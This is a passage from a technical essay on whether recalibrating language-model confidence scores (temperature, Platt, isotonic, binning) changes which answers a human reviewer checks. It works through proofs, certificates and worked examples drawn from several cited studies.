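The invariance proof holds for any model, but the AUROCs may not hold in other settings. Shen tested only small, quantized models (with parameters stored at reduced precision) and only multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence was the only signal, and nearly all the results come from one prompt format. Rewording the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA gave AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.58, so the original wording probably wasn't the main problem. Token probabilities or repeated samples might still have ranked the same answers better.

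### Why one temperature can't repair the weakest models

Temperature scaling did much worse than Platt scaling on the least accurate models. For Gemma3-1B on ARC it left an ECE of 0.262, compared with 0.030 for Platt scaling. The reason lies in how temperature acts on a single stated confidence:

$$\hat c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right).$$

If $c$ is above one half, its logit is positive. Dividing by a positive $T$ gives another positive number, so $\hat c$ is also above one half. A stated 0.90 becomes 0.555 at $T=10$ and 0.505 at $T=100$, and no temperature takes it below 0.5. (With the logits of several options, the top probability can fall below one half.)

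Suppose now that every stated confidence is above one half and the accuracy is below it. The average recalibrated confidence, $\bar c$, is then above one half for every $T$. The ECE is a sum of absolute values, which is at least as large as the absolute value of the sum:

$$ECE=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|\;\ge\;\Bigl|\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr|=|\bar c-\text{acc}|>\tfrac12-\text{acc}.$$

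Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its ECE must stay above $0.5-0.224=0.276$. The measured value was 0.283. Shen searched for the best temperature only up to 100, which turns a stated confidence of 0.95 into 0.507. That limit could account for the remaining 0.007.

The search ended at this limit in eight of the 22 pairs. Shen reports that all eight came within one percentage point of the bound, but the published accuracies and ECEs support this for only five. The other three were 1.5 to 3.0 points above the bound, which is consistent with it being a minimum.

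Platt scaling avoids the problem because of its intercept $b$. With $a=0.1$ and $b=-1.46$, a stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.22 and 0.80 becomes 0.21. Both are close to Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, and their order is unchanged.

### What ties do to the flagged set

Isotonic regression calibrated the models about as well as Platt scaling, but it merged confidence levels, reducing the average number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases, every answer got the same score.

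Even the original 20 levels allow few cutoffs. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence left 15 to 22 usable cutoffs in mathematics, while its own method of reading confidence from the model gave 372.

In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) prove that isotonic regression on $n$ graded answers can produce at most about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ distinct values, or about 30 for 200 answers. They also cite an older result that when a score is unrelated to correctness, the expected number of distinct values grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Many of Shen's AUROCs were close to 0.5, so it isn't surprising that only a few distinct values remained.

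Suppose a calibration set has five answers with a stated confidence of 0.70, three of them correct, and five with 0.80, two of them correct. The rest have higher scores and are mostly correct. Accuracy falls from 60% to 40% as the score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so isotonic regression merges the two groups at 0.50, and a reviewer can no longer use the score to tell them apart.

Histogram binning sorts the calibration answers by score, cuts them into groups of equal size, and replaces every score in a group with the group's accuracy. With groups of five, 0.70 becomes 0.60 and 0.80 becomes 0.40.

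In a new batch of 100 answers, ten have a stated confidence of 0.70, and eight of those are wrong. Another ten have a stated confidence of 0.80, and four of those are wrong. The other 80 have higher stated confidence. The reviewer has time to check ten answers.

| Recalibration | Answers the reviewer checks | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| None, or Platt with a positive slope | all ten at 0.70 | 8 |
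| Isotonic regression | a random ten of the 20 tied answers | 6 on average |
| Histogram binning | all ten at 0.80 | 4 |

With isotonic regression, the reviewer could find between two and ten errors, depending on which of the tied answers are drawn. Breaking ties by the original score would restore the original order. With time for 20 checks, the reviewer finds the same 12 errors under all three methods.

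Recalibration can therefore change the flagged set, because isotonic regression and histogram binning can give different scores the same value. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) lists isotonic regression among its recalibration methods but then states that rescaling can't change the order of scores. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) calls Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning "one-to-one functions" of the confidence. This is wrong for the last two, since a one-to-one function never gives two different scores the same value.

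*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) correctly states that strictly increasing maps leave ranking measures unchanged, that isotonic regression can change them only by creating ties, and that histogram binning can also reorder the scores. Scikit-learn's documentation page *Probability calibration* also warns that isotonic regression may change the AUROC, and it recommends Platt's method for preserving the ranking.

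Ties aren't always harmful. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves a result implying that isotonic regression can't lower the AUROC on the calibration data. In the example, a reviewer who checked the five calibration answers at 0.70 would find two errors, while a random five of the ten merged answers would contain 2.5 on average. Ties do harm when the dip in the calibration data happened by chance, as in the new batch above. Small calibration sets make chance dips more likely. scikit-learn suggests that isotonic regression needs more than about 1,000 graded answers to avoid overfitting, and Shen had 200.

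Merging scores also makes it possible to guarantee good calibration. Rossellini and colleagues show that, after isotonic regression, ECE on new answers shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows, regardless of how the scores relate to correctness. Platt scaling has no such general guarantee. But halving the upper bound on ECE for isotonic regression takes 64 times as many graded answers, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

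### A certificate for the answers nobody checks

A confidence score can rank answers and also help decide which ones may go out without review. Shen sets a limit on the error rate among the unflagged answers and looks for a confidence cutoff that meets it. A low error rate on 200 calibration questions might be luck, so Shen uses the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate.

Suppose a cutoff leaves $n$ calibration answers unflagged, and $k$ of them are wrong. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate $p$ that solves

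$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

At this error rate, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors is $\delta$, and at any higher rate it is smaller. For a cutoff chosen in advance, the true error rate is therefore at or below the bound with probability at least $1-\delta$. Shen sets $\delta$ to 0.05. Trying many cutoffs makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong by chance, so the method divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates, then picks the lowest cutoff whose bound is within the limit. If no cutoff qualifies, the model gets no certificate and a person reviews every answer.

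The same 200 questions can be used both to fit the Platt map and to choose the cutoff, because a strictly increasing map doesn't change the candidate sets of unflagged answers, which were fixed before grading. This argument doesn't cover isotonic regression, which uses the grades to form its groups.

At a 20% limit, three of the 22 pairs received a certificate. The flag rates and error recalls below follow from the published coverage, risk and accuracy on the test questions.

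| Model and task | Flag rate | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, unflagged answers | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 0.2% | 8.2% | 8.1% | at most 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 6.7% | 12.1% | 10.8% | about 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 56.4% | 21.5% | 14.2% | about 71% |

Qwen2.5-14B received its ARC certificate almost entirely because its answers were accurate. Its cutoff flags two or three of the 1,271 answers and misses nearly all the errors. On TruthfulQA, the model's overall error rate was above the limit, so the confidence ranking mattered. But checking 56% of the answers caught only 71% of the errors.

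Nineteen of the 22 pairs had an overall error rate above 20%. To earn a certificate, these models needed a ranking that left a much more accurate set of unflagged answers, and only Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA had one. The small calibration set also made certificates harder to earn. With 20 candidate cutoffs and all 200 answers unflagged, a certificate at 20% allows at most 24 errors, or 12%. Gemma3-12B received no certificate on ARC, although it was more accurate there than Qwen2.5-7B. Its test accuracy implies about 22 errors in 200, so a slightly unlucky set of calibration questions would be enough to explain the missing certificate.

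No pair received a certificate at a 10% limit. With 20 candidate cutoffs, a certificate requires that at most eight of 200 unflagged answers be wrong. Even with a single cutoff chosen in advance, the maximum would be 12, and Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on ARC implies about 16 errors. Flagging the less confident half wouldn't make a certificate easier to get, because then at most two of the remaining 100 answers could be wrong.

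### Moving a cutoff to another task

The certificate assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. To see what happens otherwise, Shen took cutoffs set for a 20% error limit on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA. Shen tested five models, first with their stated confidence and then after temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each task. "Excess" is how far the error rate among unflagged answers rose above 20%, in percentage points.

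| Model | Flag rate, as stated | Excess, as stated | Flag rate, recalibrated | Excess, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 10.8 | 0% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.3 | 0% | 1.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.1% | 29.6 | 2.1% | 29.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 85.6% | 30.6 | 100% | no answers left |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.6% | 12.6 | 65.2% | 0.9 |

All five models exceeded the limit when using their stated confidence. Most were about as confident on TruthfulQA as on ARC but much less accurate, so the old cutoff flagged almost none of their answers. The cutoff flagged most of Gemma3-4B's answers, but about half of the unflagged ones were wrong.

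Recalibration clearly helped only Gemma3-12B, but it meant flagging nearly two thirds of that model's answers. Gemma3-12B had an AUROC of 0.640 on TruthfulQA, so a stricter cutoff could remove a good share of the errors. Llama3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.519, so no cutoff could have separated its correct and wrong answers well.

The right correction also varied between models. On the 14 model-task pairs where the temperature search didn't hit its limit, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for all pairs, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one per pair. Anyone who changes the model or task therefore needs a new set of graded answers to refit the temperature.

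## When recalibration does change the order of answers

Shen's models stated one number for each answer, and recalibrating those numbers with a curve that had a positive slope kept them in order. Recalibration can change the order when a score is computed from several logits. Temperature scaling, an intercept, or a separate correction for each type of question can each move one multiple-choice question ahead of another in the reviewer's queue. The reviewer may then find more or fewer errors.

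### One temperature, several options

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three images and four classes. The arithmetic is the same for three questions with four answer options each.

| Question | Top probability, T = 1 | Other options, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 0.3 | Top probability, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
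| A | 0.450 | 0.400, 0.100, 0.050 | 0.594 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.771 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.380 | 0.300, 0.260, 0.060 | 0.575 | 0.299 |

A scores higher than B at a temperature of 1 (0.450 to 0.400) but lower at 0.3 (0.594 to 0.771). A reviewer with time for one check would pick C at either temperature, but B at a temperature of 3.

Temperature scaling raises the ratio between any two options' probabilities to the power $1/T$. In question B, the top option is twice as probable as each rival. At $T=0.3$ that ratio becomes $2^{3.33}\approx10.1$, so the three rivals together have about 0.30 times the top option's probability, and the score is $1/1.30=0.77$. In question A, the top option is only 1.125 times as probable as the runner-up, and the ratio rises to 1.48. The runner-up alone still has 0.68 times the top option's probability, which limits the score to 0.59. A low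 temperature therefore gives a higher score to a question whose top option clearly beats every rival than to one with a single close rival.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the general condition for a swap. For each losing option $j$, let $r_j$ be its probability at $T=1$ divided by the top option's probability. The score at temperature $T$ is then

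$$\hat s(T)=\frac{1}{1+S(T)},\qquad S(T)=\sum_{j}r_j^{1/T}.$$

Two questions can swap ranks only at a temperature where their values of $S$ are equal. A and B swap at a temperature of about 0.585.

When both questions have two options, $S$ is the single term $r^{1/T}$ for each, so the question with the smaller $r$ stays ahead at every temperature. A yes/no question can still change places with a four-option question.

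Suppose the top answer has a probability of 0.60 on the yes/no question and 0.80 on the four-option question, with the remaining 0.20 split evenly among the other three options. At $T=2$ these scores become 0.551 and 0.536, so the yes/no answer now ranks higher, although it started 20 percentage points lower.

One can work out how far apart two questions may start and still swap. Let $R=(1-p)/p$ be the odds against an answer with top probability $p$. For a given $R$, the value of $S(T)$ lies between $R^{1/T}$, when one rival has all the remaining probability, and $(K-1)^{1-1/T}R^{1/T}$, when all $K-1$ rivals share it equally. Comparing these extremes shows that a swap requires

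$$\frac{R_{\text{lower}}}{R_{\text{higher}}}<(K-1)^{|T-1|},$$

where "higher" and "lower" refer to the two original scores and $K$ is the larger number of options. With $K=2$ the limit is 1, which rules out swaps. With four options, an answer at 0.80 could fall behind answers scored as low as 0.70 at $T=1.5$, and as low as 0.57 at $T=2$. These are extreme cases, and the number of actual swaps depends on how the model spreads its remaining probability.

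Kubaty and colleagues show that reordering happens in practice, at least for images. They study early-exit networks, which have classifiers at several depths and stop at the first one whose confidence is high enough. The network should stop at a classifier if that classifier is right or if no later one would be. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut one network's average ECE from 0.21 to 0.02 and raised the AUROC for this stopping decision from 0.82 to 0.83. On a set of photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.84. A strictly increasing map would have left both AUROCs unchanged, though they don't measure the detection of wrong answers.

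The best temperature for calibration may be the wrong one for ranking. When Kubaty and colleagues multiplied the fitted temperatures by 0.3, the network became overconfident but reached a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the calibrated version. They chose the stopping cutoffs so that a set share of images stopped at each depth, so the improvement must have come largely from the order of the images.

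### An intercept on a yes/no score

Recalibration can also change the order of answers to two-option questions if the correction includes an intercept. For example, a yes-or-no model answers "yes" when $z$, the logit of its probability for "yes", is positive and "no" when $z$ is negative. Its confidence is $\sigma(|z|)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in Platt scaling.

| Question | Logit | Answer and confidence | Logit plus 1 | New answer and confidence |
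|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | yes, 0.881 | 3 | yes, 0.953 |
| E | −2.5 | no, 0.924 | −1.5 | no, 0.818 |

Adding 1 raises the probability of "yes" for both questions without changing their order. But confidence depends on the distance from zero, which grows for D and shrinks for E. Any intercept above 0.25 gives D higher confidence than E. An intercept above 2.5 would also change E's answer to "yes", and so change which answers are wrong.

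Shen's use of Platt scaling avoided reordering because it corrected the confidence in the chosen answer. Applying the same formula to the probability of "yes" can reorder the queue, so you can't tell from the method's name alone whether the ranking stays the same. As long as no answer flips, the intercept preserves the order within the "yes" answers and within the "no" answers, but shifts one group relative to the other. This helps a reviewer if the model is too confident when it answers "no".

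Methods with more parameters extend this to many options. Vector scaling adjusts each option's logit separately, and matrix scaling lets each new logit depend on all the old ones. On an image set with 200 classes, Kubaty and colleagues measured an AUROC for stopping of 0.73 without recalibration, 0.74 with temperature or vector scaling, and 0.70 with matrix scaling. Matrix scaling also raised the ECE from 0.13 to 0.19, possibly because it has many parameters to fit. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using vector scaling to choose which predictions to trust, citing work by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which it consistently lowered AUROC.

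### A separate temperature for each group

Temperature scaling can reorder two-option questions only if different questions get different temperatures. Suppose one group of questions gets $T=2$ and another gets $T=0.5$. In the first group, a raw score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. Setting $T=2$ takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. In the second group, a raw score of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1. Setting $T=0.5$ squares the odds, giving 16 to 1, or a score of 0.94, so the second answer now ranks above the first.

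If these corrections are right, the reviewer can find many more errors. Suppose the first group has 100 answers, all with a raw score of 0.90, and 25 are wrong. The other group has 100 answers, all with a raw score of 0.80, and six are wrong. A reviewer who has time for 100 checks and uses the raw scores would check the second group and find six errors. After recalibration, the reviewer would check the first group and find 25. Temperatures fitted to an unrepresentative sample could just as easily switch the reviewer from the group with more errors to the group with fewer.

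*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* applies separate temperatures to Laya, an open-weight typed-decision model. Such a model reads a text, a question and a list of user-supplied options, and returns a probability for each option in one pass. The test covered 1,065 synthetic items, including support tickets and hardware faults, which a language model labelled.

| Question type | Answers | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Fitted temperature |
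|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3–5 options | 681 | 68.7% | 0.633 | 0.75 |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | 72.2% | 0.947 | 4.20 |
| Rating, 3–5 levels | 89 | 58.4% | 0.667 | 1.03 |
| Yes/no | 25 | 96.0% | 0.843 | 0.47 |

The fitted temperatures were applied in addition to those already built into Laya. Before this, the ECE was 0.073 over all the answers but 0.143 when averaged over the four question types. The overall figure was lower because the model was overconfident on long lists of options and underconfident on short ones, and these errors partly cancelled when both types of answer fell into the same confidence group. Adding a single temperature of 2.43 raised the overall ECE to 0.173. Separate temperatures, tested on answers not used to fit them, lowered the average over question types from 0.143 to 0.073.

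The raw scores would also have misled a reviewer. Of the 270 answers on long lists, 75 were wrong, but half of the 270 had a confidence of about 0.999 or higher. A reviewer starting from the lowest scores would have checked most of the short-list answers first, although those were only slightly less accurate. Recalibration moved the middle 80% of the long-list scores to between 0.41 and 0.93, where they overlapped with the short-list scores.

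One experiment suggests where the gain comes from. Its goal was to accept answers without review while keeping the error rate among them near 10%.

| Scores and cutoffs | Answers accepted | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, one cutoff | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| Recalibrated scores, one cutoff | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| Raw scores, one cutoff per question type | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Setting a separate cutoff on the raw scores for each question type did almost as well as recalibration, without changing the order of answers within each type. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from treating the question types differently. Because the flag rates differ (93.1% against 53.7%), we can't tell from this experiment how many more errors recalibration would catch for the same number of checks.

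Smaller groups of questions may need separate corrections. Within the short-list questions, Laya was underconfident by 0.22 on Japanese texts and overconfident by 0.15 on Arabic ones. The multilingual set had only 322 questions in 12 languages, so some of this spread is probably chance. The fitted temperatures also worked less reliably on new question sets. They reduced the average calibration error for 31 of 33 versions of Laya when the test answers came from a random split, but for only 21 when the answers came from a set left out of the fitting.

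Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited Laya alongside Jev, a closed model of the same kind, and found a related problem with language. A cutoff chosen on English data to keep at least 95% of Jev's accepted answers correct met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales (languages or regional variants). Confidence still separated right from wrong answers fairly well in the audit, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96. A score can therefore rank answers well within one test set and still need a different correction on another.

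Even the way a model reports its confidence can reorder questions of different types. According to Brom, Jev converts a top probability $p$ on a question with $k$ options into

$$c=\frac{kp-1}{k-1},$$

so that an even spread over the options scores zero. For a fixed $k$ this is strictly increasing. But a top probability of 0.70 on a yes/no question becomes 0.40, while 0.60 on a 12-option question becomes 0.56. Anyone who puts both questions in one queue gets a different order from the one the top probabilities give.

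Laya also reports a confidence based on entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the options. Brom proves that with three or more options this can order answers differently from the top probability. For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has a higher top probability than one with 0.55, 0.45 and 0, but its entropy-based confidence is lower, at 0.14 compared with 0.37. The difference was small on 1,040 of Laya's answers. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports an area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, of 0.187 for top probability and 0.197 for entropy.

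### The dispute over image classifiers

Image-classification researchers had already disagreed about whether calibration helps to find errors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for this purpose. They tested four types of network on the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and another on the larger ImageNet.

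Many of the tested methods act during training. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Focal loss gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. The table compares these with ordinary training for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of wrong predictions that are also left unflagged when the cutoff leaves 95% of the correct ones unflagged.

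| Training | AUROC | Errors left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 45.9% |

Label smoothing lowered AUROC the most, and focal loss barely lowered it. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the way these methods reduce overconfidence, which brings average confidence closer to accuracy but can leave correct and wrong predictions less separated than before. AUROC fell less on CIFAR-100, from 0.850 with ordinary training of the same network to 0.840 with mixup and 0.829 with label smoothing.

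The published risk figures imply error rates of about 6% to 7%, so the cutoff in the last column flags roughly 8% of the images for every method. At that flag rate, mixup caught slightly more errors than ordinary training, although the difference was not much larger than the variation between training runs. It was also slightly ahead in the other three networks, despite a lower AUROC in all of them. Mixup evidently harmed the ranking mostly among the more confident predictions, which a reviewer who can check only a few images never reaches.

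None of this contradicts the proof that strictly increasing maps preserve the ranking. Platt and temperature scaling start from a finished network, whereas training with mixup or label smoothing produces a different network, with different answers as well as different scores. Comparing that network with an ordinarily trained one therefore involves two sets of errors.

Zhu and colleagues also concluded that temperature scaling fails to improve error detection. Galil and colleagues (2023) found that it can help, and Rabanser and Papernot cite small measured improvements from that work and from Cattelan and Silva's *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023). Either result is possible when there are more than two classes, because temperature scaling favours some ways of spreading probability among the classes below the top one over others. Whether that helps depends on which of these patterns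 tend to occur with mistakes.

### Ranking error and the attempt to settle the dispute

Rabanser and Papernot set out to measure how much of a classifier's shortfall comes from ranking. Let $\eta$ be the true probability that an answer is correct given its input, the quantity Dey and colleagues call $m(Z)$ when $Z$ is the whole input. At coverage $c$, let $A_c$ be the unflagged answers and $A_c^*$ the same number of answers with the highest values of $\eta$. The ranking error is the difference in their average accuracy:

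$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)=E[\eta\mid A_c^*]-E[\eta\mid A_c].$$

Suppose half of 1,000 answers have a 95% chance of being correct, the other half have a 65% chance, and a reviewer can check 500. With the best ranking, the 500 unflagged answers all come from the better half, so their expected accuracy is 95%. If the actual score instead leaves 400 answers from the better half and 100 from the worse half unflagged, their expected accuracy is 89%, and the ranking error is 0.06. Over 500 answers, this adds 30 expected missed errors. Since the model is expected to make 200 errors in total, the poorer ranking lowers error recall by 15 percentage points.

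Ranking error is only part of the distance to a perfect ranking. With overall accuracy $a$, that distance is

$$\Delta(c)=\min\left(1,\frac{a}{c}\right)-E[\eta\mid A_c]=\left(\min\left(1,\frac{a}{c}\right)-E[\eta\mid A_c^*]\right)+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c).$$

In the example, the distance is $1-0.89=0.11$. Even the best ranking would leave 0.05 of that, because nobody can tell which of the answers with a 95% chance will turn out wrong.

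Rabanser and Papernot bound the part that remains under the best ranking with two terms, one for noise in the data and one for the limits of the model. They add further terms for small test sets, imperfect training and changes in the data. The term for the model's limits is hard to interpret. For example, it comes to 0.96 when a two-class model correctly picks class 0 on an input where that class has a 98% chance, even though no better prediction exists. This difficulty doesn't affect the definition of ranking error.

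To see which methods reduce the distance, they trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and averaged results over five runs. They compared four scores:

- the top probability from ordinary training
- the same probability after temperature scaling
- the score from self-adaptive training, which revises uncertain training labels as it goes
- the average prediction of an ensemble of five networks, each trained from a different random start

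Their summary measure was the area between the actual and perfect accuracy curves over all coverage levels. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all three networks but left this area almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training slightly reduced both the ECE and the area. The ensemble reduced the area the most but required five times as much training.

An ensemble provides information that a single set of logits lacks. When its members disagree about an image, averaging their predictions lowers the confidence, even if each member assigns high confidence to its own prediction. Averaging can also change the predicted class, so the comparison reflects better predictions as well as better ranking, although the area is measured against a perfect ordering at each method's own accuracy.

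Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the networks contained information about errors that their confidence scores left out. They trained a small second network to predict mistakes from the image classifier's internal features. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew substantially during training, both with and without temperature scaling. For self-adaptive training and the ensemble, the advantage changed little. This fits Dey and colleagues' distinction between a badly scaled score and one that lacks information, since temperature scaling can correct only the scale.

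Under this explanation, the results of the image-classifier studies conflict less than they seem to. Temperature scaling can improve the ranking a little, as Galil and colleagues found, but it adds no new information about the image. Larger improvements need a different source of confidence. Training methods can change the ranking in either direction, which explains both the losses from label smoothing and the small gains from self-adaptive training.

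### Does temperature scaling rarely reorder a language model's answers?

Rabanser and Papernot repeated the comparison on a small scale with Gemma 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter language model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects. The confidence score was the top probability for the first token of the answer. They fitted the temperature on separate questions and built an ensemble from five fine-tuned copies of the model. Temperature scaling again lowered the ECE and left the area measure unchanged, while the ensemble improved both.

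The paper describes this work as preliminary and makes this comparison on a single model. The area also averages over every possible flag rate, so swaps that help at one rate could cancel swaps that hurt at another. The result therefore supports the claim that temperature scaling brings little average benefit, but it doesn't measure how many answers change places.

Rabanser and Papernot argue mathematically that swaps should affect a vanishingly small share of inputs, because two questions have equal scores only at isolated temperatures, and only if their logits are finely tuned. This doesn't follow. A pair swaps whenever the temperature at which its scores are equal lies between 1 and the fitted temperature, so the fitted temperature doesn't have to match it exactly.

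In the paper's three-option example, one question has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and the other has 0, −0.1 and −3. The first question has the higher confidence score at $T=1$ (0.576 against 0.512) but the lower one at $T=3$ (0.411 against 0.428). The scores are equal at about $T=1.72$, and the order stays reversed at every higher temperature. Small changes to the logits would move the crossing point slightly without removing it. The paper doesn't count how many pairs swap order between $T=1$ and the fitted temperature, so it doesn't show whether swaps are rare.

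Two other results suggest that the number of swaps can be substantial. In the GPT-4.1 study described earlier, temperature scaling lowered the AUROC by 0.021. The 296 correct and 258 wrong placements form 76,368 pairs. If every placement got the same temperature, the drop means a net loss of about 1,600 correctly ordered pairs. Swaps in opposite directions cancel in this figure, so the total may be higher. The drop is too small to show that scaling generally harms the ranking, but the AUROC would not have changed if the order had stayed the same. The fitted temperature of 16.5 also allowed far more swaps than a value near 1 would.

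Laya provides more direct evidence. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* states that temperature scaling "cannot reorder anything", which is true of the options within one question. But its plot of scores before and after scaling is a cloud of points rather than a curve, because the new score depends on the whole set of probabilities. For long lists of options, the fitted temperature of 4.20 allows very large changes in order between questions. Part of the cloud may come from rounding, since 99% of those questions had at least one option with a recorded probability of exactly zero. Increasing the small number used in place of these zeros lowered the fitted temperature to 2.84 or 2.25.

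The claim that scaling rarely reorders answers is therefore an assumption for language models. A tester can check it for a particular model by comparing the answers flagged before and after scaling at the planned flag rate. This requires no graded answers beyond those used to fit the temperature. If scaling replaces three of 100 flagged answers, the number of errors found can change by at most three. If it replaces 40, the number could rise or fall by up to 40, and the tester would need to grade the answers that entered or left the flagged set to learn which ranking finds more errors.

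## Content moderation and automation gates: fixed thresholds against fixed flag rates

At a fixed flag rate, scaling with a single temperature never changes which answers are flagged on a two-option task. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows how much calibration can improve while the reviewer's queue stays the same. Hu turned seven safety benchmarks into one task, in which a model reads a piece of content, such as a prompt, a dialogue or a statement about a group of people, and either marks it as unsafe or leaves it alone. (Hu calls this "flagging", but here flagging means sending an answer for review.) Each benchmark supplies about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The confidence score is the larger of the two options' token probabilities.

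Hu tested six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four guards (models built for moderation). All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the items, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The average fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change any label or the order of the confidence scores.

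### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Hu measures how well confidence ranks errors by the area under the risk-coverage curve. Sort the answers from most to least confident and let $r(c)$ be the error rate among the most confident share $c$. The area is the average of this error rate over all coverage levels:

$$AURC=\int_0^1 r(c)\,dc.$$

A lower average error rate is better. Suppose a model gives four answers and only the third most confident is wrong. Counting from the most confident answer, the error rates after one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the wrong answer were the least confident, the average would be 0.0625.

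OLMo-2-7B had a lower ECE than Gemma-2-9B before scaling (0.127 against 0.168), but its area was three times as large (0.246 against 0.082). Part of that difference has nothing to do with ranking, because OLMo got 32% of the items wrong and Gemma only 17%. With error rate $e$, a random order gives an area of $e$ on average, and a perfect order gives

$$e+(1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

OLMo's area should therefore lie between 0.059 (perfect order) and 0.322 (random order), and Gemma's between 0.016 and 0.173. The last column of the table shows how much of the distance from random to perfect each model covered.

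| Model | Error rate | ECE | ECE after scaling | Area | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.082 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.137 | 54% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.246 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.300 | 49% |

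Gemma still ranks its errors better than OLMo does after this adjustment. Llama has the worst area, but mainly because it makes so many errors. Relative to what was possible, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than OLMo's did.

Comparing two scores for the same decisions avoids the problem of accuracy. Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. In all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but had a larger area. For OLMo, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.040 and an area of 0.305, while token probability had an ECE of 0.127 and an area of 0.246. Anyone who chose between the two scores by ECE would have picked stated confidence, which ranked OLMo's answers barely better than chance.

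The guards show a similar split. Hu excluded one benchmark on everyday morality. On the remaining six, all four guards had a lower ECE than the general models' average of 0.205, and three also had a smaller area than the general models' 0.140. The fourth, ShieldGemma, had an ECE of 0.178 but an area of 0.174, and it missed half of the harmful items. The training data for two of the guards overlaps with the benchmarks, so their results may be too favourable.

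### Gains over random review

Hu also measured the effect of having people review the least confident half of the items. Random review leaves the error rate among the unflagged items unchanged on average, so any reduction in that rate is the gain from choosing items by confidence. The error recalls in the table are calculated from Hu's published error rates.

| Model | Error rate, unflagged half | Gain over random, points | Error recall at 50% flagged | Error recall at 20% flagged |
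|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.4% | 9.2 | 84% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.4% | 8.9 | 76% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 12.0 | 80% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.0% | 13.5 | 76% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 24.7% | 7.4 | 62% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2% | 13.2 | 64% | 25% |

The gain is a poor way to compare models because a model with more errors has more to gain. If $G$ is the gain and $f$ the flag rate, then

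$$\text{error recall}=f+(1-f)\frac{G}{e}.$$

Llama has the second-largest gain, but dividing that gain by its 46% error rate puts its recall only 14 points above the 50% that random review would achieve. Qwen2.5-32B has a smaller gain but catches a much larger share of its errors.

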